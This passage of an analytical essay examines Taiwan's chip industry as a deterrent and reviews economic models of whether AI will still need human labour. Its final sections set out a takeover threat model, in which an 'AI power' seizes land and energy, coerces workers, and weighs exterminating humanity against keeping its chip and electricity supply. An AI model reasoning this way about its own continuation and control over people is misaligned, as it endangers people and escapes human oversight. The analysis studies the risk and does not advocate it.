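An army that captured a chip plant intact could not keep it running for long. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply other essential tools. McCallion cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. If these suppliers stopped sending parts, chemicals and software, the plants would have to shut down when their stocks ran out.

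Taiwan's chip plants might not survive a war in working order. A US congressional commission warned in 2021 that an uncontrolled shutdown would damage equipment that takes months or years to repair or replace. Many engineers might also leave, and skilled chip workers are already scarce.

A brutal occupier might keep the engineers at work by threatening their families, and Liberman's study of occupied industrial countries suggests that such methods can be effective. But threats against people in Taiwan would not make a Dutch company deliver spare parts. The surviving share (s) is therefore very low for advanced chips, even under a ruthless occupier. It is probably higher for older chips, because China already makes many of them and can replace more of the equipment.

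In 2022 a Chinese economist nevertheless argued that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. This is the reasoning Copeland describes, but the plants would stop working if captured. McCallion points out that China keeps trying to build its own chip industry and hire away Taiwanese talent, and infers that China doesn't plan to get chips by conquest. This is weak evidence, since a government could build its own industry while also preparing for conquest.

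Even an occupier that wanted the industry would not need most of the population. TSMC employs fewer than 100,000 people, and Taiwan has about 23 million.

### What China would lose

If China attacked Taiwan and could not use the captured chip plants, it would lose whatever it now gains by buying from them. In August 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued that the company's role in the Chinese economy was a deterrent rather than a risk (Taipei Times, 2022).

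China needed foreign chips. Its government had wanted Chinese firms to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for chips by 2020, but they met only 5.9 per cent. Not all the rest came from Taiwan, but Chinese factories also use Taiwanese chips in the phones and computers they assemble for foreign companies, and they would have little to assemble if deliveries stopped.

The United States has already cut off some of the chips China would lose by attacking Taiwan. In 2020 it made TSMC stop supplying Huawei, then one of TSMC's biggest customers. On 7 October 2022, two days after McCallion's paper came out, it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. American firms such as Nvidia design nearly all of those AI chips, and TSMC makes them. The Trump administration later relaxed some of the restrictions.

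*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) gives some evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese companies. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it did not have enough. A war would not cut Chinese firms off from Taiwan's best chips if they already cannot buy them.

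TSMC's sales suggest that the controls have left most of the ordinary trade in place. Customers headquartered in China provided about a fifth of the company's revenue in 2019 and 11 per cent in 2024, but its total revenue more than doubled over that period, so sales to those customers grew in dollar terms. The figures also leave out chips in foreign companies' products assembled in China. The controls have therefore weakened the deterrent effect of the chips most useful in AI much more than that of chips in phones and household goods.

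### Why the factories could become a target

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Taiwan's chips might even give China a reason to attack. The United States has a narrow lead over China in AI, and that lead depends heavily on better chips. Almost all of those chips come from Taiwan, and export controls keep most of them from China. Stopping production would therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might attack partly to prevent it.

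China could seize Taiwan's chip plants to deny their output to the United States. Export controls increase the incentive to do this. By restricting China's access to the chips, they reduce what it would lose if production stopped. They also make the plants more important to the American lead, so China would gain more from halting production.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, an attack would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese government that wanted to cause such damage would have a reason to act sooner. China's president, Xi Jinping, has also told the armed forces to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan, though this does not mean that he has decided to invade.

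The article has much better evidence about American thinking than about Chinese thinking. It quotes American officials who say that neither the United States nor China can risk letting the other get far ahead, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily tell whether Xi expects AI to become so powerful. China seems to care more about using AI in robots, factories and weapons. Xi also has reasons to wait, including a weak economy and corruption scandals that have raised doubts about the army.

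Destroying the factories would not quickly end the American lead either. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the shortage would worsen only as companies tried to expand or replace them. That delay would matter most if Beijing's leaders thought the next year or two would decide the contest. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves say politics will remain the main influence on China's decision.

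### A claim older than the chips

The Chinese Communist Party has wanted to take Taiwan since it won the civil war on the mainland in 1949, decades before the chipmaker TSMC was founded in 1987. A 2005 Chinese law calls for force if Taiwan becomes independent or if peaceful unification becomes impossible, and it makes no exception for economically important industries. China therefore wants Taiwan mainly for non-economic reasons. Trade with Taiwan can make an attack more expensive for China but cannot satisfy its claim to the territory.

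McCallion concludes that chips are a poor deterrent. If economic losses can deter China, it will wait to attack until it can make its own chips. If China is willing to fight the United States, which would harm it far more than a chip shortage, the shortage will not stop it.

This argument oversimplifies the choice. A leader who is nearly undecided about a war might be put off by one more drawback added to the others, even a fairly small one. If China waited until it was self-sufficient, Taiwan might also gain many years of safety, since China fell far short of its 2020 target.

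Beijing's view of the benefit of taking Taiwan can also change while the chip trade stays the same. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) distinguish what China would lose by attacking from the "cost of restraint", which is how much China dislikes leaving the dispute unresolved. They think the cost of restraint has risen because people in Taiwan increasingly don't feel Chinese, and because Beijing suspects the United States of encouraging this. At the same time, China's growing military strength has made it look as though China would lose less by attacking.

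The United States was also protecting Taiwan decades before it bought advanced chips there. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would not give military aid to the Chinese Nationalists on the island, but he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait that June, after the Korean War began. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth and says that the United States has been keen to keep the Communists out of Taiwan since 1945, but that date is too early.

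Taiwan's long peace is poor evidence that its chip industry deters invasion. For most of that time China lacked the ships and aircraft to invade, especially against American opposition. It gained a more capable force at about the same time as TSMC became the world's leading chipmaker, so it is hard to tell whether the chip industry has offset China's military gains.

### Threatening to destroy the factories

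McKinney and Harris did not think Taiwan could rely on the existing shield. They argued in a US Army War College journal that the United States was losing its ability to deter China by denial, which means convincing it that an attack would fail. They preferred deterrence by punishment, which means convincing China that it would regret taking Taiwan even if the attack succeeded.

McKinney and Harris's best-known proposal was a threat to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The United States and Taiwan would plan the demolition, perhaps with a mechanism to trigger it automatically, and the evacuation of the engineers. *Broken Nest* predicts, in a passage that Electronics360 quotes, that China's high-tech industries "would be immobilized" just as the country was fighting a major war. McKinney and Harris also wanted the United States to reassure Beijing by making the existing situation more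 tolerable for it.

Critics objected that the demolition would hurt Taiwan rather than China. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan needs advanced chips to make missiles, and suggests an embargo on chip sales to China instead. In December 2021, China's Taiwan Affairs Office posted an article saying that the mainland was definitely not pursuing unification because of TSMC. Beijing had an obvious interest in playing down the threat, but its claim to Taiwan predates TSMC.

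Taiwanese officials also rejected the idea of blowing up the chip plants. In October 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators it was unnecessary because China could not run the plants without ASML's equipment. This is a strong objection, since destroying a plant that China could barely use would deprive it of little. The threat to blow up the Swiss tunnels mattered because Germany could otherwise have used them. According to a Bloomberg report of May 2024, ASML can also disable its most advanced machines remotely, so it could stop the plants from abroad without explosives.

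The threat to destroy the plants adds most to deterrence if China expects Taiwan to surrender quickly and foreign suppliers to resume deliveries after a few months, because China would then have a real chance of keeping the plants. But the people of Taiwan would lose their main industry along with their independence, so they might prefer a government that left the plants alone. The threat also would not deter China if it wanted the plants stopped in order to slow American AI.

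### Whether chips would bring American help

The United States has no treaty that obliges it to defend Taiwan, and it deliberately leaves unclear whether it would. Some people argue that it would intervene because losing Taiwan's chips would badly hurt the American economy and the armed forces, which use advanced chips in equipment such as F-35 fighters.

McCallion accepts that a chip shortage would be serious but denies that it would justify a war. He argues that fighting China would harm the United States much more than losing the chips would, even if neither side used nuclear weapons. He recommends calming relations with Beijing and using the time to build plants elsewhere. He also warns that a rapid American military build-up around Taiwan could persuade China to attack before its chances got worse.

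The United States could successfully defend Taiwan and still lose its supply of chips, because fighting around the island would damage the plants or cut off their electricity and supplies. The chips therefore give it a strong economic reason to deter a war but much less reason to fight one once the factories have stopped, and China may expect American leaders to realise this. The United States would also not have to fight to keep China from using the plants if their suppliers could shut them down.

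A blockade, unlike an invasion, might leave the plants undamaged. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, so chip production would stop if fuel ships could not get through. American warships might restore production by escorting those ships to the island. This gives the United States a stronger economic reason to intervene than it would have in an invasion, though intervening would still risk war.

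Lutnick has argued that American dependence on Taiwan's chips makes a rescue harder. In a television interview in September 2025, he said he had asked the Taiwanese, "if you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" (Liu, in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*). His point was that the United States needs chips to fight, and a war would cut off the supply. Lutnick had a reason to make this case, since he was trying to get factories for his own country. The argument is still plausible for a long war, although stockpiled chips would help in a short one.

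### Estimates, war games and opinion polls

Several organisations have tried to estimate the cost of a conflict over Taiwan. McCallion cites work by RAND, an American research organisation, by the news magazine Nikkei Asia, and by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with the American chip industry's trade association. Bloomberg's economists published a later estimate in January 2024.

| Estimate | Assumed event | Estimated loss |
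|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2016 | A year of severe war between the United States and China | 5–10% of American output and 25–35% of Chinese output |
| BCG, 2021 | Taiwan's contract chipmakers stop for a year | $490 billion in sales for electronics makers |
| Nikkei Asia, 2022 | Sanctions on China like those on Russia, without American military intervention | More than $2.6 trillion of world output |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | A war that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |
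| Bloomberg, 2024 | A blockade of Taiwan | 5% of world output |

Each figure depends on assumptions about how much trade would stop, for how long, and how quickly companies could adapt. The estimates measure different things, so they cannot be added together, but they support McCallion's claim that a war would cost much more than a chip shortage alone. They also suggest that China would suffer more than the United States. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China loses 16.7 per cent of its output, the United States 6.7 per cent and Taiwan 40 per cent.

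The BCG figure is now much too low. BCG put the yearly revenue of all Taiwan's contract chipmakers at $42 billion, but TSMC alone made a profit of $22 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Deng, 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*). The estimate also counted only the sales that electronics makers would lose, not the losses to businesses that use their products.

Estimates of who would win a war over Taiwan differ widely. McCallion writes that the United States "tends to lose" in American war games, citing a RAND analyst's 2019 remark. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris report a claim by a Chinese analyst with navy connections that China aims to win within 14 hours, while American and Japanese forces would need 24 hours to respond. The claim is hearsay, and 14 hours is a very short time to conquer an island of 23 million people.

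The Center for Strategic and International Studies published a more open war game in January 2023. Its researchers simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times, varying factors such as Japan's role and the readiness of American forces. Taiwan remained independent in most of the games, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and thousands of troops within weeks. Taiwan lost when it fought alone. Even when the defence succeeded, the war left the island without electricity and basic services, so its chip plants could not have been running.

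Each war game starts after China has decided to invade, so none can show whether the chips would have prevented that decision. The games are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, if Taiwan's survival depends mostly on American intervention, chips can protect the island only by making intervention more likely or by preventing the war.

In October 2021, the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation found that 65 per cent of respondents in Taiwan thought the United States would send troops if China attacked. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and the United States sent weapons but no troops. When the foundation polled about a thousand adults in March 2022, only 34.5 per cent expected American troops to defend Taiwan. American dependence on Taiwan's chips had hardly changed in those five months, so the fall suggests that many people judged the chance of rescue by how the United States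 acted elsewhere.

A think tank funded by Taiwan's defence ministry surveyed about 1,200 people in September 2024. It found that 61 per cent considered an attack unlikely in the next five years, and 52 per cent expected the United States to send forces if one came. The rise from 34.5 per cent in another organisation's earlier poll may not be a real recovery, because the two polls worded their questions differently. People in Taiwan have no special knowledge of what leaders in Beijing and Washington would do. Their expectations matter mainly because they may affect how much Taiwan spends on its own defence. McCallion thinks belief in the silicon shield has helped keep that spending low.

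### Moving production to the United States

The United States wants to stop depending on Taiwan. In the September 2025 interview, Lutnick said it was vital for Taiwan to have the United States produce 50 per cent. Many people in Taiwan took this as a demand to give up half the island's chip production. According to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025), he meant that American factories should make half the chips Americans use. Cheng said Taiwan had never agreed to a 50–50 split and would not.

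In January 2026 the governments of Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on trade and investment. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit. In return, the general American tariff on Taiwanese goods would fall from 20 per cent to no more than 15. The memorandum gives no deadline for the investments.

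It also gives chipmakers an incentive to build in America. Suppose a Taiwanese company plans an American plant that can make 100,000 wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) a month. During construction, it may import 250,000 a month from Taiwan without paying the special duties the United States plans to put on chips. After the plant opens, the limit falls to 150,000. If the company then sold all the plant's output in America and used its whole quota, 40 per cent of its sales there would be American-made. Lutnick had wanted American plants to reach a share of 40 or perhaps 50 per cent.

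Taiwan's chips gave its negotiators leverage, but not enough to settle the question of American tariffs. In February Cheng called moving 40 per cent of the supply chain "impossible" and said that the newest technology would always start in Taiwan. A wider trade agreement followed that month, subject to review by Taiwan's legislature. Taiwan also planned to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029 under the agreement, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. In June the United States had still not announced its special chip duties, and Cheng hoped it would wait until Taiwan's exemptions were settled, Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported. In July the United States set a new 10 per cent tariff on some Taiwanese goods, with the final rate depending on a separate investigation (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final*, 2026).

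TSMC's plans for Arizona have grown quickly. The company announced a $12 billion project in 2020, raised the total to $165 billion in March 2025 and added $100 billion on 16 July 2026. The new money is for its most advanced generations of chips and for packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a working unit. Chen (2026), in *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*, counts 12 planned chip plants and a research centre. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, promised to move as fast as possible but gave no timetable.

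Most of TSMC's planned Arizona complex does not exist yet. In July 2026 the first plant was increasing production of 4-nanometre chips, and TSMC expected to start installing equipment in the second plant late that year and in the third in September 2027. The fourth site was still being prepared (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). In 2025, chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). In June 2026 TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American firm Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States.

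Other companies could make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, but not soon. Elon Musk reportedly plans a huge chip complex in Texas, and an analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years.

In mid-2026 President Trump suggested that the United States could have half the chip market by the time he left office. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded on 2 July that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026)). He said TSMC planned 16 plants in Taiwan and that America would never have that many, according to ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026). Two weeks later TSMC announced the extra $100 billion. With 12 plants planned for Arizona, the gap is smaller than Kung's remark suggested,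 but plants vary in size, and those in Taiwan will probably open sooner. Kung is likely to be right for the next several years, and Trump's target looks out of reach by January 2029.

The United States can become less dependent on Taiwan without matching its chipmaking capacity, because it only needs enough chips for its most important uses. Olson made a similar argument about wartime shortages. A few Arizona plants might keep the armed forces and some data centres supplied while other buyers went without.

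### Weaker protection or closer ties

Many people in Taiwan fear the investment will make the United States less willing to defend them. Hsu Yu-chen, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, called the 50–50 proposal "outright plunder" and said it would weaken the silicon shield. Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research warned moving so much capacity would damage the network of suppliers that makes the island's industry efficient.

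Others think the plants will tie the United States and Taiwan together. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) fears that they will. He welcomes the plants but thinks they may come to look like a bribe that gives the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. He does not want the United States to fight a nuclear-armed China over that interest.

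Both readings could be right at different times. While TSMC is building in Arizona, the project needs the company's engineers, research and suppliers in Taiwan, so an attack on the island would endanger a growing American investment. That need will shrink as more of the work moves to the United States. Americans would then have less reason to rescue Taiwan, but China would also have less reason to attack it to slow American AI. The most dangerous period may come just before the plants are ready, if Chinese leaders want to disrupt American AI while they still can.

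Cheng's policy of keeping the newest technology in Taiwan would preserve some American dependence for longer, but it may not protect the island if older generations of chips are good enough in an emergency. If the Arizona plants can eventually run without Taiwan, American customers could keep buying from TSMC after the island had fallen, much as Germany kept getting bearings from SKF's factories at Schweinfurt when deliveries from Sweden shrank.

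## Economic models of whether AI systems would still need human work

Taiwan's customers can reduce their need for its chips by building plants elsewhere. AI companies are building systems that could similarly reduce the need for human work. If people ever faced an AI power, meaning an AI system, or a group of humans and AI systems, that could overpower them, being needed might not keep them safe, but they would lose any protection it did give if they were no longer needed.

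Economists have mostly studied what people would earn once AI could do every job. Wages are relevant here because employers pay for work only if they would lose something without it.

### Trading with a better worker

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting humans to keep useful work. David Ricardo made the idea famous in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Two parties can both gain by trading even if one of them is better at everything, because an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to another. Here is an example with invented numbers:

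| | Designs in an hour | Or repairs in an hour | Cost of one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half a design |

Suppose an AI power needs two repairs. If it does them itself, it has time for only 96 designs. If it gives the human one design for each repair, it can make 100 designs and keep 98. The human ends up with two designs instead of the one they could have made in that hour. The trade would still benefit both sides if the AI were ten times faster at each task, because a repair would still take it as long as two designs.

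However, the human needs land and energy to live. Suppose the AI power could use them to run more AI, which would do five repairs an hour. At two designs per repair, those repairs are worth 10 designs, while trading with the human gains the AI power only two. The AI power would therefore do better by taking the land and energy, unless it would lose more than eight designs an hour by doing so. Ricardo's argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each side keeps what it has.

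The human could also lose the land without violence. The AI power could offer a landlord up to 10 designs an hour for it, and a human tenant, whose work is worth at most four designs an hour, could not match that. A human who owned the land could rent it to the AI power and live well without working. What happens to people therefore depends on what they own and whether anyone enforces their ownership.

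A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about resources, arguing that humans will have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if AI can replace them perfectly and needs fewer physical resources. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any job a person can.

### Smith on scarce computing power

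The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at every job. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals. Computing power is always finite, which limits how many copies of an AI can run, but human brains don't use any of it.

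Smith gives an example in which one unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour-long doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human doctor keeps the job.

Many technologists told Smith that compute would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that more AI would make society richer and increase what it wanted from AI, so AI's time would become more valuable. This reply is the weakest step in the argument, because compute could grow faster than the supply of very valuable things to do with it. If the best other use of a unit of compute fell below $1,000, AI would start taking appointments. If it fell to $500, a human who did a fifth as much good as the AI could charge no more than $100.

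When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible, not certain. This outcome requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to humans, and the argument assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. He now described the main economic danger as AI using up the land and energy that people need, and recommended legal limits on data centres.

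Smith doubts that energy is the main limit on the supply of compute. The cost of a chip plant has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. If chips are the limit, taking a person's land and electricity would not produce five more repairs an hour, because the AI power would have no chips to run there. This is a good reason to think AI will not soon price people out of food. But people and machines build chip plants, so capable enough AI could build more of them.

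### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, even though they could still pull carts and so presumably had a comparative advantage in something. The economist Tyler Cowen included this decline in a 2013 list of the limits of comparative advantage.

Smith explains that horses competed with other uses for scarce resources. Their food was getting cheaper, but they took up city land and people's time, which became worth more in other uses after motor vehicles arrived. Similarly, land and energy in the earlier example could become too valuable to use for supporting a human.

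Many people find the comparison misleading because humans can learn new jobs, own property and vote. Property and votes are the more important differences, since learning new jobs would not help much against AGI, which by definition could learn them too. Smith expects most governments to limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before people starve.

Governments have not always done this. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Growing cash crops is thought to have made it worse. India was then under British rule, and Indians could not vote the government out. An AI power might likewise be able to ignore voters and property owners.

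### Barnett on scarce land and energy

Matthew Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that although people would always have a comparative advantage in something, the work might not pay enough to buy food. The essay *Why I’m worried about job loss* likewise objects that the theory of comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the benefits.

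Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output. With slightly different letters, it is

Y = T · Lᵃ · Mᵇ · Nᶜ.

Y is output, T is the level of technology, L is labour, M is machines and buildings, and N is land or any other essential resource that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1. In the model, AGI can replace workers in every task, so it counts as labour.

If labour and machines both become n times as plentiful while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by n⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both would halve wages, and a millionfold increase would cut them to about a quarter. To keep wages level, technology would have to double in the first case and quadruple in the second. With these numbers, technological progress could make up for the shortage of land for a long time.

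Barnett thinks technological progress could keep AI workers from pushing wages down for many years, but not forever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow at some point, and after that each additional AI worker would push wages down.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because hunger reduced the number of workers until pay recovered. AGI would remove that floor, because AI systems would keep working even when people starved. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which might use much less energy than a person and get more done.

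Wages might also fall sooner if AI workers multiply faster than the things they work with. The world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would take far longer. But AI could speed up construction and invention, so Barnett is less sure of this argument.

Barnett guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These odds do not come from the formula. The argument about the limits of technology makes an eventual fall more plausible but gives little reason to expect it within 20 years rather than 500. Barnett also acknowledges that laws might protect human jobs and customers might prefer to hire people.

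Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predicted in *Life after work* that most people would become much better off even as their wages collapsed, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. They had already founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a commercial interest in this prediction. In his earlier article, Barnett was also optimistic overall, but warned that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

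### Restrepo on the cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages if compute grew without limit. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any job, including physical work done through machines, with a finite amount of compute, and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and doing science. Other work is "supplementary", meaning the economy can grow even if the amount of it stays fixed. This might include hospitality, the arts and customer support.

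In this model, AI eventually does all bottleneck work, even work in which humans have a comparative advantage. Suppose a growing economy needs more repairs as it makes more designs. If only humans did repairs, the number of humans would limit the whole economy, so AI has to do repairs too. A person who does two repairs in an hour then saves the AI a twenty-fifth of an hour, in which it could make four designs. Competition among employers would bring the person's hourly pay to the value of those four designs.

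More generally, people who do bottleneck work earn the value of the compute that would replace them. Those who do only supplementary work that AI has left to them earn less; otherwise it would be worth automating their jobs. Smith's doctor, for example, produces only $200 in an hour, while replacing that hour of work would take a fifth of a unit of compute, which is worth $400 in engineering.

After AI has taken over the bottlenecks, human work simply adds to what compute produces. If C is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers and r is the compute needed to replace each one, output in the simplest case is proportional to

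C + rH,

and labour's share of income is rH/(C + rH). The following table uses 100 workers and sets r at 1:

| Compute | Total output | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

Workers in the last row earn as much as those in the first, but output would fall by only 1 per cent if they all stopped working, so a good wage is poor evidence that workers are indispensable. In today's economy, the same stoppage would do far more damage than labour's share of income suggests, because essential work would go undone and machines would stand idle.

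Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so they would not accept less outside it. But the argument fails if the zone needs a scarce resource such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise.

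This removes much of the apparent conflict with Barnett. Wages could fall below subsistence while income from land rose by more than wages fell, which would be good for landowners and terrible for workers who owned nothing. Both results also assume that the AI economy respects property, but an AI power could take over the zone.

In a second version of the model, AI also does science, so each unit of compute becomes more productive over time. The paper's formulas imply that wages would then keep rising, though more slowly than output, and labour's share would still approach zero.

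Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as the computers, and compute would have to double at least 16 times to catch up. But AI may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, so human work could lose its importance much sooner.

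Some people think customers will always want a human therapist or nurse. Restrepo answers that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child better treatment to preserve that touch. Many human customers might still prefer human actors or waiters, but an AI power that did not share this preference would have no use for them.

### How sudden the change could be

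Restrepo expects automation to be gradual if compute is the limit. Total wages would rise throughout, although workers in a particular trade could lose income for a while. If the limit is instead knowing how to automate a task, companies would automate it as soon as they learned how. People doing the last unautomated tasks could earn very high wages until then, because everything else would depend on them, but their wages would then drop suddenly.

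The economist Anton Korinek describes a similar pattern in a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*. He expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse, after which the economy could run without people. High wages before the threshold would therefore not mean that people would remain necessary for long.

### What AI still needed people for in late 2026

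AI companies are trying to automate their own research, which makes it a useful place to see how much people are still needed. OpenAI measured how far AI agents were speeding up its research in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates for tasks that researchers handed to agents:

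| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks are not a fair sample of all research, because people chose which ones to delegate and may have become better at choosing. The agents were also much better at some jobs than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

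OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff for three months' access to the best agents.

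Anthropic found that its AI, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this figure.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helps greatly with some steps while slower human work holds up others.

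The evaluation organisation METR found a clearer acceleration at Anthropic, whose models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the difference, though it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. All three companies still needed their researchers in late 2026, but at OpenAI and Anthropic the share of work AI could do was growing within months.

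The wider economy depends on people even more. Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to reduce hiring of young workers, but it has not caused mass unemployment. Pay and benefits still make up about half of gross domestic income in the United States, far above the 1 per cent in the last row of the earlier example with 100 workers.

AI may depend on people for physical work longer than for research. People build and repair the power stations, chip plants and data centres that AI runs on. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots worldwide at the end of 2024, when there were more than 3 billion workers. Most of those robots repeat a few movements in places designed for them. Even if AI could control a robot as well as a person controls a body, companies would need years to manufacture enough robots to replace most manual workers.

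*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, projects how AI might affect pay. In its most extreme scenario, AI makes economic output 32 per cent higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without AI, as employment moves towards them. These results come from a model's assumptions, not observations. Even in this scenario, people still have plenty of work in 2030.

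### Whether the need would last

AI systems now need people mostly because of problems that more research and investment could fix, such as poor judgement, unreliable code and a shortage of robots. That need would last only if people remained cheaper than their replacements even after AI could make its own chips and robots. Smith's argument gives a reason to expect this as long as chips are scarce. In Restrepo's model, human work could keep some value indefinitely, but an AI economy would eventually lose very little by going without it. If Barnett is right about land and energy, such an economy might even gain by using people's share of them for something else.

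Laws could also keep people in work, for example by requiring that judges be human or that a person sign off on medical decisions. A company that obeys the law would then need people, but an AI power able to ignore the law would not.

Unlike the earlier customers of small states, AI companies are working on replacements for human labour while they still depend on it, and they are paying people to help. British inventors, by contrast, did most of their work on machines for Indian cotton after the American supply had failed.

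## Whether being needed would protect humans from AI powers

If an AI power could defeat every army and police force that humans control but still relied on people for some things, humans would be in roughly the position of a small state with a valuable export. Their safety would depend partly on whether the AI power could take what it needed by force and how soon it could do without them.

### What an AI power might need

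The table gives rough answers for an AI power that emerged while the physical economy was still much as it was in late 2026.

| What humans supply | Could an AI power take it without the people? | How much would survive the taking | Time needed to replace the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | No, but it could force people to work | Most simple work, less skilled work | Years, while it built robots |
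| Recorded knowledge | Yes, by copying it | Nearly all | None |
| Unrecorded skills | No | Little, if the skilled people died or fled | Months or years |
| Chip factories | It could take the buildings but not run them | Very little | Many years |
| Land | Yes | Nearly all | None |
| Power stations and grids | Yes, but people operate and repair them | Much at first, less as equipment failed | Years |
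| Legal consent | No, but it could ignore the law | Nothing | None, once nobody could enforce the law |

AI's dependence on people to run chip factories and supply electricity gives them the best protection for now. An AI power that killed everyone would probably lose most of its electricity within weeks, and it could not replace its chips as they wore out. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a strong reason not to exterminate humanity in the next few years.

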